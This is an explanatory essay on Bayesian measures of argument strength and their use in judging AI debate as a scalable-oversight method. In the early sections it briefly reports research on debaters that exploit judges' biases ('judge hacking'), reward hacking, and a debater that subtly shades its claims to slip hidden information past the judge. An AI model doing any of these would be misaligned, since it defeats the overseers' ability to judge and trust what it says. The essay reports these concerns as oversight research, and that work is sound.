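# Using Bayesian models of argument strength to judge AI debate and persuasion

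## Persuasive arguments, strong arguments and true conclusions

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems with more knowledge than their own. Debate can only work if good arguments tend to win, so testing whether it works requires an account of what makes an argument good. Psychologists and philosophers have developed Bayesian theories of ordinary human argument, which use probability theory and treat reasons as good to the degree that they make a conclusion more probable. It is an open question whether these theories can also serve as a standard for AI systems that argue in front of people.

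Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates of this sort with members of the public as judges. In a debate about the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor, one debater had to defend the statement that the reactor had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy. The other had to defend the statement that it had never generated any plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) or sustained a reaction. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers matched the two statements in detail and rough length so that neither would look better on its face. The judges, who had no expertise in the subject, picked an answer before reading the debate and again afterwards. The first statement is true, but a judge who knows nothing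 about fusion has to rely on the arguments to work that out.

An argument's persuasiveness is how far it actually shifts the judge's belief, and its strength is how far its reasons should shift that belief. Whether its conclusion is true is a separate question.

A persuasive argument can easily be weak or have a false conclusion, and a strong argument can fail to persuade. Suppose the debater on the false side dwells on fusion's long history of missed deadlines, and this persuades the judge, who has heard the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. The argument is weak as well as misleading, because a reactor that set a record could easily have the same history of missed deadlines as one that never worked. If the debater on the true side replies that 59 is too unusual a number for anyone to have made up, that argument is just as weak, since unusual numbers are no harder to invent than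 round ones, yet it may bring the judge to the right answer. If the same debater points out that detectors around the reactor counted neutrons with the energy that fusion gives them, the argument is strong, but it may not persuade a judge who doesn't know what neutrons have to do with fusion.

A strong argument can also have a false conclusion. A drug can pass a well-run toxicity trial and still turn out to harm people. The trial gave doctors a strong reason to think the drug was safe, and they were right to find it convincing, even though the conclusion was false. Similarly, a patient who dismisses a positive result from a reliable test, and who happens to be healthy, has resisted a strong argument for a false conclusion. A debater who can only repeat that the reactor set the record because it set the record has a true conclusion but gives no reason to believe it.

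Researchers who run debates tend to score persuasion and truth but not argument strength. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, many from a university debate team, argue about short stories that the judge had not read. A debater's score rose with the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, and the judge's score rose with the probability given to the correct answer. Neither score measured whether the winning argument deserved to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) see a basic tension in this kind of scoring, since an incentive to persuade the judge need not be an incentive to be honest.

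Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can pursue some other purpose, because it often has several accurate ways to win and can choose among them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a debater shades its claims slightly, too little to lose the debate, and so passes the judge information about a matter nobody asked about. The amount in each round is small, but it can add up over many rounds.

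### Why logic was not enough

The oldest test of a good argument is logicians' test of validity. An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin reported that nearly everyone took a fallacy to be an argument that "seems to be valid but is not so".

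That definition is both too narrow and too broad. It misses the circular argument about the reactor, which is valid because its premise and conclusion are the same statement, so one cannot be true while the other is false. It also covers many arguments that people sensibly rely on, as long as they look valid. For example, a doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a rash could be wrong, so the inference is invalid, but it is still reasonable.

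A looser test of form would not help much, because good and bad arguments can share a form. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) compare the textbook example "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with the argument that a drug is not toxic because proper tests found no toxic effects. Both argue from an absence of evidence, and neither is valid, but only the drug argument gives a decent reason to believe its conclusion. The arguments differ in content, since toxicity tests can detect toxicity and we have no good test for ghosts. This difference is one of degree, which logic cannot capture by classifying arguments only as valid or invalid.

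### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Probability theory has as many grades as anyone could want. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds that person should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a claim H and evidence E, in symbols:

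P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge starts out thinking there is a one in three chance that the reactor set its record, which is odds of 1 to 2. A debater produces a newspaper report of the record, and the judge accepts that the report is genuine. There was an 80% chance of such a report appearing if the record happened and a 10% chance if it did not, because newspapers sometimes exaggerate. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. Multiplying 1/2 by 8 gives 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 and the judge should now be 80% sure that the reactor set the record.

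Both halves of the ratio matter. If newspapers printed such stories 80% of the time whether or not anything had happened, the ratio would be 1 and the report would provide no evidence, however impressive it looked. The missed deadlines also have a ratio close to 1, as does Hahn and Oaksford's example "God exists, because God exists". That argument is valid, but it changes nobody's mind because it adds no new information.

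Hahn and Oaksford use that example to separate how convinced a person ends up from how much an argument has changed the person's belief. The likelihood ratio is one way to measure the change, and from here on "strength" means this ratio unless another measure is named. A second judge, who starts at 10% where the first started at one in three, ends up at about 47% after the same newspaper report with the same ratio of 8. This judge has weighed the argument perfectly and still picks the wrong answer. A wrong verdict in a debate is therefore not by itself proof of bad judging, since two people can agree about how strong an argument is and still reach opposite verdicts.

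Multiplying likelihood ratios gets clumsy when there are many arguments. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes log odds the natural scale for keeping a running total of a debate. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit. The first judge starts at −1 (odds of 1 to 2), the newspaper report adds 3, and the judge arrives at +2 (odds of 4 to 1). If the opponent then offers an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the total falls by 2 to zero, or even odds.

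Arguments add in this way only when they are independent, which means that if the claim is true, finding one piece of evidence doesn't change the probability of finding the other, and the same holds if the claim is false. A second newspaper that copied its story from the first adds no evidence, though a judge may well feel that the case is twice as strong.

Persuasiveness can be measured on the same scale, by how far an argument moves the judge. The judge who went from one in three to 80% moved by 3 units, which equals the strength of the report. A judge who went from one in three to 94% (odds of 16 to 1, or +4) would have moved by 5 units, and something other than the report's strength would account for the extra 2.

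### Scalable oversight and the 2018 debate proposal

People who train AI systems routinely face the fusion judge's problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that much recent progress has come from tasks where a program can check the result, such as a formal proof or code that has to pass tests. A program can't check the results of many other tasks. Their example is an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many small choices, and it might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up whichever looked most surprising. Even an expert would find the finished work very difficult to judge directly.

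Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable.

Ordinary training from human feedback does not do this, because it teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Michael and colleagues observe that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. As a comparison for debate, they built a deliberately harsh version of this situation called consultancy. A single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the expert but hears from no opponent.

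Debate adds the opponent. In the game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing against copies of themselves, much as programs have learned Go. Nothing in these rules forces an agent to lie; the two may even give the same answer. (Experimenters have often assigned the sides, as Carro and colleagues did, so that one debater has to defend a falsehood.)

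"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the agents think decides the answer, and nothing about the beaches or Alaska in summer.

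Irving and colleagues give a case where one line of argument is provably enough. Suppose an agent claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but the agent must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. The opponent picks that half, the agent splits it again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues generalised this to show that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class in complexity theory that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They rightly called this an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained agents do not play perfectly.

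When the judges are human, debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." "AI safety via debate" calls this its central claim, treats whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and offers some early evidence. In an informal game with a photograph hidden from the judge, an honest player says that it shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed a dog, has to say that the green is a blade of grass and then explain why there is no green above or below it. In a more formal experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two agents committed to different digits took turns choosing them. The lies that still worked mostly involved eights and nines, where this judge was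 easy to fool.

In this section's terms, the premise is that persuasiveness will follow strength when an opponent can object, and that strength will follow truth when both debaters are skilled. Irving and colleagues themselves raised doubts about this. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument higher because they already agree with its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat.

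They also noticed a problem that is easy to see on the log-odds scale. Their game stays short because a debater wins by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's points. That is fair for a proof, which fails if any step is wrong. But if a case consists of three independent arguments worth 3, 1 and 1, refuting one of the small ones still leaves 4, and a judge who rejects the entire case has made a large mistake. They suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

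Researchers have since begun to train models with debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that this makes models less likely to collect reward without doing the task properly than standard training on feedback from another AI system does. This makes it more urgent to know what the judge should reward.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, hold that an argument's strength depends on its content, as measured by probabilities, so even a textbook fallacy can be a good argument. Argumentation theorists such as Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Douglas Walton instead judge arguments by the rules of reasonable discussion, such as the rule that a speaker must defend a claim when someone challenges it. Researchers on AI oversight worry more about the judge than about the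 standard for a good argument, because people make predictable mistakes that a debater trained to win may learn to exploit. This failure is known as judge hacking.

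## When a fallacy is a good argument: the Bayesian view

Critical-thinking textbooks sort bad arguments into types, such as the argument from ignorance (nobody has shown otherwise, so it is true), the slippery slope (one small step will end in disaster) and the appeal to popularity (everybody believes it, so it is true). A student who has learned these types can supposedly spot a bad argument without knowing anything about its subject.

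Hahn and Oaksford think this is a mistake. Most types of fallacy include good arguments as well as bad ones, and only the content distinguishes them. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples of that fallacy are weak but not unsound. Korb (2004), in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, independently examined a range of deductive, inductive and causal fallacies and found more merit in them than people generally grant.

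One fallacy Korb discussed is affirming the consequent. The doctor who inferred an infection from a fever and a rash committed it by reasoning back from the symptoms to an illness that would cause them. The fewer other illnesses cause both symptoms, the stronger the argument. Another is the post hoc fallacy, such as crediting a recovery to the pill taken before it. That argument is weak if many people recover just as quickly without the pill, as nearly everybody with a cold does.

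### Arguments from ignorance

Hahn and Oaksford's example of a good argument from ignorance was that a drug is not toxic because proper tests found no toxic effects. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, work out its strength from three numbers. The test's sensitivity, n, is the probability that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Its selectivity, l, is the probability that it shows no effect if the drug is not toxic. The prior, h, is the probability that the drug is toxic before anyone runs the test. Bayes' theorem then gives

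P(toxic | effect seen) = nh / [nh + (1 − l)(1 − h)]

P(not toxic | no effect seen) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

Suppose that n is 0.7, l is 0.9 and h is 0.5, and imagine 200 drugs, half of them toxic. The test shows an effect for 70 of the toxic drugs and 10 of the harmless ones, so the probability that a drug is toxic if the test shows an effect is 70/80, or 0.875. Of the 120 drugs for which the test shows no effect, 90 are harmless, a probability of 0.75.

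Both arguments are decent, but the positive one is better. Its likelihood ratio is 7 (0.7/0.1), against 3 for the negative one (0.9/0.3), because a harmless drug rarely shows an effect by accident while a toxic one escapes notice three times in ten. In general, the positive argument leaves its hearer more convinced than the negative one when

h²n(1 − n) > (1 − h)²l(1 − l)

If h is 0.5 and the test is better than guessing (n + l is more than 1), this holds exactly when selectivity is higher than sensitivity. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests are like this. A smoke alarm that never misses a fire but also goes off for burnt toast has higher sensitivity than selectivity, so its silence is much better evidence that there is no fire than its sounding is that there is one.

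People often reject such reasoning with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in 2002 when UN inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) proves that the slogan is false under three fairly mild conditions. The person must not already be certain, must take everything they know into account, and must have looked for something that was more likely to turn up if the hypothesis was true. If bear tracks are more likely when a bear has visited, then a lack of tracks is more likely when no bear has, since the probabilities of tracks and no tracks add to 1 in each case. So someone who looks for tracks and finds none should become less confident that there was a bear.

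The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. Someone who glances at a patch of snow where a visiting bear would leave tracks one time in twenty, and sees none, has learned very little (a ratio of about 1.05 in favour of no bear), and someone who never looks has learned nothing. Stephens adds that clean snow is also no evidence if a friend in the cabin always covers up bear tracks.

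The ghost argument is weak for the same reason as the glance at the snow. Its evidence is that nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist. If ghosts exist, such a proof is impossible, so the evidence has a probability of 1. If they don't exist, the evidence is still nearly certain, because we have no good test for ghosts. If there is a 1% chance that someone would have disproved them in that case, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A person who thought ghosts had a one in a thousand chance of existing should barely change that estimate.

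A rival explanation is that the believer in ghosts has improperly shifted the burden of proof to the sceptic. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the argument as bad without explaining why. A lack of disproof would be an adequate reason for belief if someone could have been expected to find a disproof, so we need to know that the evidence is weak before we can say that the believer has given no reason.

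### Epistemic closure

The ghost argument also goes from the lack of a denial to a positive conclusion, but that step is not necessarily a fallacy. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic. Someone asks the organiser whether Smith is coming, and the organiser says that Smith hasn't said he isn't. Whether this is a good reason to expect Smith depends on how reliably people reply.

Suppose a share c of the people who aren't coming write to refuse, and nobody who is coming does. The probability of receiving no refusal from Smith is then 1 if he is coming and 1 − c if he isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − c). This ratio is 1 if none of the people who aren't coming write, 2 if half of them do, and 10 if 90% do.

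The quantity c measures epistemic closure, the degree to which a source would have contained a piece of information had it been true. A railway timetable is almost completely closed, so a traveller can safely conclude that a train does not stop at a station the timetable leaves out. A newspaper archive is far from closed on whether two countries signed a secret treaty.

The strength of an argument from silence depends on exactly which messages are missing. Suppose nine in ten people who aren't coming send a refusal, and nine in ten who are coming send an acceptance. If the organiser says that Smith hasn't refused, a listener who knows nothing else should use a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of Smith coming. But if the organiser knows that Smith hasn't written at all, the remark is true but badly misleading, because one person in ten stays silent in either group and the right ratio is 1.

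Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, allow for this by letting a source affirm the claim, deny it or say nothing about it. Saying nothing is evidence only if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. Their example is a university reference for James, a would-be mathematician, which mentions only that he is punctual and polite. The letter counts against him if it comes from his maths teacher, who would surely have mentioned any talent for maths, but the omission is almost no evidence if the writer is a tutor who meets him once a term.

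A judge in an AI debate makes the same inference whenever a debater doesn't challenge an opponent's claim. If the debater would have challenged 80% of false claims and no true ones, the lack of a challenge has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the claim. The ratio is lower if the debater might have missed the error or had no room to answer. Turns in the fusion debate were very short, so a judge should treat the lack of an answer there as only weak evidence for a claim.

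Not everyone accepts that closure explains every good argument from ignorance. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents some that are good even though the claim could have been true without anyone knowing it. The presumption of innocence seems to be an example. A court acquits for lack of proof, even if a guilty person could easily have left no trace. A Bayesian can reply that an acquittal is a decision, and that the jury need not believe the defendant is innocent to make it. The decision also reflects how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. I think this reply is right in spirit, but it relies on how bad each mistake would be as well as on probabilities.

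### Slippery slopes

Slippery slope arguments usually end in advice about what to do, so the harm they warn of is central to them. Hahn and Oaksford therefore use decision theory, in which the force of a warning is the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. If a policy brings a benefit B but raises the probability of an outcome with harm H by p, the warning outweighs the benefit when p × H is greater than B.

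Their textbook example is the argument that automatic weapons shouldn't be banned because a ban would be the first step towards a communist state. That outcome may be terrible, but a ban is very unlikely to lead to it. If getting there took five further steps, each with a generous 50% chance of following from the one before, the probability of reaching the end would be about 3%.

Some slippery slope arguments are stronger than others. Hahn and Oaksford find the argument that legalising cocaine would increase heroin use more convincing than the same argument about cannabis, because the increase seems more probable with cocaine. An argument's strength also depends on how bad the outcome would be. In their example, if legalising cannabis were equally likely to increase heroin use and reggae listening, only the heroin use would be much of a reason against it. They also point out that legal historians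 have documented real slippery slopes, and that salespeople deliberately create them by asking for a small favour before a large one.

Because of this multiplication, a debater can also easily make a warning sound stronger by describing a worse outcome. An outcome ten times as bad makes up for a probability one-tenth as large, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance of political upheaval from a 0.1% chance. People still disagree about what to evaluate in these arguments. Stancu (2026), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, proposes combining a "soft" Bayesian approach with pragma-dialectics, van Eemeren and Grootendorst's theory of argument as a discussion with rules.

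### Circular arguments

"God exists, because God exists" is a hopeless argument on any account, but few circular arguments are so simple. Hahn and Oaksford compare two that share a subtler structure. One is that God must exist because the Bible says he does, and the Bible is the word of God. The other is that electrons exist because 3-centimetre tracks appear in a cloud chamber (a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails), and such tracks are the signature of electrons. Each argument assumes its conclusion, because the Bible cannot be the word of God unless God exists, and the tracks cannot be the signature of electrons unless electrons exist.

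If belief were all or nothing, neither argument could support its conclusion. With degrees of belief, a person can treat the interpretation as a possibility and ask how well it accounts for what they see. Suppose, with invented figures, that electrons, if they exist, have an 80% chance of producing such tracks, and that when electrons don't produce them, stray smudges do 2% of the time. The probability of the tracks is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.80, if electrons exist and 0.02 if they don't, a ratio of about 40.

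For the Bible, suppose there is an 80% chance that God would be responsible for such a book if he exists, but a 90% chance that people would have written one without him. The ratio is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9)/0.9, or about 1.1. The two arguments differ because there are many other plausible explanations for a holy book and few for the tracks. Hahn and Oaksford add that people's priors affect how convincing they find each argument. Priors do affect how strongly people believe the conclusion after hearing the argument, but a believer and an atheist who both accepted these figures should agree that the argument from the Bible is weak.

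The electron case is also a problem for a rule that some argumentation theorists prefer to probability. Under this rule, the conclusion of a chain of reasoning is only as strong as the weakest link in the chain. The claim that the tracks are the signature of electrons presupposes that electrons exist, so it can never be more probable than the claim that they do. Hahn and Oaksford point out that, under the rule, no cloud chamber experiment could make anyone more confident that electrons exist.

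### Appeals to popularity

Dedrick (2019) quotes a passage saying that almost every introductory critical thinking textbook treats appeals to popularity as fallacies. Dedrick discusses these appeals alongside Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

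The same calculation works with likelihood ratios. The opinion of someone who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If seven such people believe a claim and three reject it, three of the believers cancel out the three doubters, and the other four give a ratio of 1.5⁴, about 5. But if all seven believers got the idea from the same website, they count as one person, and the three independent doubters outweigh them. On a question where people are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, a majority in favour of the claim is evidence against it.

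van Laar (2023), in *Arguments from Popularity*, acknowledges the importance of probability-based accounts but observes that typical appeals to the popularity of a policy are something else. Someone who says that the council should build a swimming pool because most residents want one is not using the residents' opinion as a sign of some further fact.

### Posterior, change in belief and likelihood ratio

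Bayesians agree that argument strength is probabilistic but disagree on how to measure it. Oaksford and Hahn compared the two drug arguments by their posteriors. Korb uses the difference between posterior and prior. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, call the posterior an argument's strength and the difference its force. They also use the posterior divided by the prior, which they call the impact of a reason. The likelihood ratio is a fourth option.

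The drug test shows how much these can differ. The table applies the same test as before (n = 0.7, l = 0.9), first to a drug with a 50% chance of being toxic and then to one with a 10% chance.

| Argument | Prior for the conclusion | Posterior | Difference | Impact | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect seen, so toxic | 50% | 87.5% | 37.5 points | 1.75 | 7 |
| No effect seen, so safe | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 | 3 |
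| Effect seen, so toxic | 10% | 43.8% | 33.8 points | 4.38 | 7 |
| No effect seen, so safe | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 1.07 | 3 |

For the drug that is probably safe, the clean test looks like a better argument by the posterior but a worse one by the difference and the impact. Most of that 96.4% posterior reflects what the hearer believed before the test. The difference and the impact are flawed too, because they shrink when the hearer is already nearly convinced. A hearer who starts at 90% can rise by at most ten points, however good the argument. Only the likelihood ratio is the same for both drugs, which makes it the best of the four measures for judging a debater, who should get neither credit nor blame for what the judge believed beforehand.

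The ratio still depends partly on prior opinion, because it compares a claim with its denial, and a denial can cover many possibilities. If the fusion reactor did not produce a record 59 megajoules, it may have produced 50, or it may never have worked. A mistaken newspaper report of a record is much more likely if the reactor produced 50, so the ratio depends on how probable the judge thinks each case is. This dependence disappears when a debate has two fixed answers and the judge knows that one of them is right.

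Godden and Zenker use these measures to restate the standard for a good argument in informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments mostly without formal methods. Informal logicians call an argument cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. In Godden and Zenker's version, a reason is relevant in the conclusion's favour if its impact is greater than 1, and sufficient if it raises the conclusion's probability from below a threshold to that threshold or above. The threshold depends on the situation, and might be just over 50% in one setting and far higher where the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

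This shows that the criteria are not independent, although informal logicians tend to assume they are, because a reason cannot be sufficient without being relevant. Godden and Zenker also object to using the threshold to decide whether to change one's mind at all. In the third row of the table, the toxic effect raises the probability only to 43.8%, which is insufficient if the threshold is 50%. A doctor who ignored it for that reason would be making a mistake, because a second, independent test with the same result would bring the probability to about 84%.

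Acceptability concerns how sure the hearer is of the premise itself. Godden and Zenker account for it with a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which averages the posteriors for a true and a false premise, weighted by how probable the premise now is. Suppose the drug initially has an even chance of being toxic, and the lab's notes are so smudged that the doctor is only 60% sure they record an effect. The probability of toxicity is then 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 62.5%, rather than the 87.5% it would be if the doctor were certain.

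### Objections

Some critics think that probability is the wrong scale. Walton describes a trial in which a small man accuses a large man of assault. It is implausible that the small man would attack someone so much stronger, but also that the large man would attack him in front of witnesses and risk a charge. Walton concludes that a claim and its denial can both be plausible, whereas their probabilities must sum to 1. Hahn and Oaksford answer that this is just conflicting evidence, which the court must eventually combine. Suppose exactly one of the men struck first, and someone gives a 60% probability to the small man and 50% to the large man. That person would pay $6 for a bet that returns $10 if the small man struck first, and $5 for the same bet on the large man, and so would spend $11 to get back $10 whoever struck first. Hahn and Oaksford's answer is stronger than Walton's objection,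 at least where a judge must reach a verdict.

A more common complaint is that priors are subjective, so the same argument could be good for one person and bad for another. Hahn and Oaksford accept this and consider it a virtue, since speakers have always had to adapt their arguments to their audience. They add that people's beliefs will converge given enough shared evidence, unless someone starts with a prior of exactly 0 or 1, which no evidence can change. Two people with different priors should still agree about which of two arguments is stronger, unless they also disagree about the likelihood ratios.

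The reply is weakest on that last condition. It deals with the prior, but likelihoods are matters of opinion too. A laboratory can count how often a drug test goes wrong, but nobody can count how often a newspaper would report this particular record if it had never happened. A judge who distrusts newspapers will give a different figure from one who doesn't, and a short debate usually won't contain enough evidence to bring them to agreement. The theory can still usefully trace their disagreement to a particular number, but it cannot always show which judge is right.

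Walton and the philosopher Robert Ennis doubt that people can assign exact probabilities to everyday premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that nobody needs exact probabilities, just as nobody needs to measure a shelf to a hundredth of a millimetre. A judge could use ranges, or five values from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", and then check whether changing them changes the conclusion.

For the newspaper report of the fusion record, the earlier figures were an 80% chance of the report if the record happened and 10% if it did not. If the first figure could be anything from 70% to 90% and the second anything from 5% to 20%, the likelihood ratio lies between 3.5 and 18. A judge who started at one in three should end up somewhere between 64% and 90%. The strength of the report is very uncertain, but across the whole range the judge should think the record more likely than not. Rough figures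 are therefore good enough to tell a strong argument from a very weak one, but not to rank two arguments of similar strength, and a score to two decimal places would be falsely precise.

Complete ignorance is harder to put into numbers. Hahn and Oaksford discuss an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, where the coloured balls are half red and half blue. Someone who knows nothing more might give white a probability of one half (white or coloured) or one third (white, red or blue). Hahn and Oaksford reply that nobody can be neutral about every description at once, and that drawing balls from the urn will correct either starting point. This is fair, but a debate judge may have to decide with very little evidence to correct the starting point.

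The most damaging objection is that a Bayesian can make any argument look strong by choosing suitable probabilities. The analysis of the circular arguments above is open to this objection. Someone who says that the Bible is the word of God is asserting a fact, but the analysis replaced that assertion with an inference from the book's existence to its best explanation. Likewise, the probabilities that made the electron argument strong came from a great deal of physics that is not stated in the argument.

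Probabilities constrain one another, which partly answers the charge. Anyone who defends the ghost argument by claiming that we could easily have disproved ghosts must also accept that our failure to detect any is strong evidence against them. Researchers can also ask people for their probabilities separately and then check these against their verdicts, as Harris and colleagues did for the reference letter. But the charge is correct about analyses made up afterwards to fit a verdict. A Bayesian score for an AI debater would mean little unless the judge had estimated the likelihoods without regard to which side they helped.

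### What Hahn and Oaksford did not claim

In 2006, Hahn and Oaksford claimed only that their success with several fallacies made a general theory more credible. They wrote that they had not provided the definitive formal treatment of the fallacies, which would have to cover most of the traditional list, let alone established that probability is a sufficient theory of argument strength. Others have since extended the approach, and Godden and Zenker's survey of it includes common patterns of argument, such as the appeal to expert opinion, as well as fallacies.

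Hahn and colleagues also distinguish a theory of how strong an argument is from an account of how people evaluate one, and they say the latter is still needed. A good measure of content would not replace rules of discussion. Hahn, Harris and Oaksford (2013) note in *Rational argument, rational inference* that an argument can go wrong because the evidence is weak or because one party refuses to let the other speak. Even a judge who can measure the strength of arguments can't take a debater's strongest argument into account if the debater never gets to present it.

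## How much a speaker's word is worth

A debate judge seldom sees the evidence. A judge told that detectors around the fusion reactor counted neutrons has only the debater's word for it. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, distinguish two ways of depending on a speaker. Sometimes the speaker's endorsement is the evidence, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis because a doctor gave it. At other times the speaker passes on evidence from elsewhere, as when a laboratory sends that doctor a test result. The doctor must then allow for the chance that the laboratory mixed up its samples.

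In the Bayesian view, a speaker's reliability affects how probable the evidence is, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio. Critical-thinking textbooks have traditionally held instead that an argument should be judged on its content, whoever makes it. They list both the appeal to authority and the ad hominem argument, which attacks the speaker, as fallacies.

### The source reliability model

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use a model of testimony that follows the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. A reliable speaker makes a claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false. An unreliable speaker pays no attention to the truth and makes the claim with probability a in either case. If the hearer thinks the speaker is reliable with probability r, the likelihood ratio of the speaker's statement is

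[rp + (1 − r)a] / [rq + (1 − r)a]

Suppose a neutron detector gives a signal 90% of the time if fusion is happening (p = 0.9) and 10% of the time if it isn't (q = 0.1). Reliable speakers report the reading faithfully, and unreliable ones toss a coin to decide what to report (a = 0.5). If 80 of 100 speakers are reliable and fusion is happening, then on average 72 reliable speakers and 10 unreliable ones will report a signal, 82 in all. If fusion isn't happening, 8 reliable speakers and 10 unreliable ones will, 18 in all. The ratio is 82/18, or about 4.6. If only 20 of the 100 speakers are reliable, the totals are 58 and 42, and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

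The table gives the ratio for evidence of different strengths, with a still at 0.5.

| Strength of the evidence itself | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.2 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (p = 0.6, q = 0.4) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Good (p = 0.9, q = 0.1) | 9 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Very good (p = 0.99, q = 0.01) | 99 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Conclusive (p = 1, q = 0) | no limit | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

The benefit of better evidence depends on who reports it. Replacing good evidence with very good evidence makes the report eleven times as strong if the speaker is certainly reliable, but only 8% stronger if r is 0.2. However impressive the evidence sounds, the ratio can't exceed 1 + r/[(1 − r)a]. So a hearer who starts at even odds and is 60% sure of the speaker should never get beyond 80% on that speaker's word alone.

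The rate a is easy to overlook, but it has a large effect on the ratio. If r is 0.8 and the evidence is good, the ratio is 7.4 if an unreliable speaker would make the claim only 10% of the time, but 3.3 if they would always make it. For the same reason, praise from a critic who likes every restaurant is little evidence that a restaurant is good.

### When an attack on the speaker is a good argument

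In this model, an ad hominem argument is good to the extent that it gives the hearer a reason to lower r and that the hearer was relying on r. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) compares two examples. In one, someone recommends investing in her own company, and a third person objects that she is a sociopath. In the other, a doctor advises a patient to give up smoking, and a third person objects that the doctor smokes. Only the first objection seems reasonable.

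They attribute the contrast to what the hearer already believed. Suppose the speaker's evidence is conclusive if she is reliable, and the attack lowers r from 0.99 to 0.5. An investor who began at 50% rises to 99.5% on the speaker's word, then falls to 75% after the attack. A patient who began 80% confident that giving up was good advice rises to 99.9%, then falls only to 92%.

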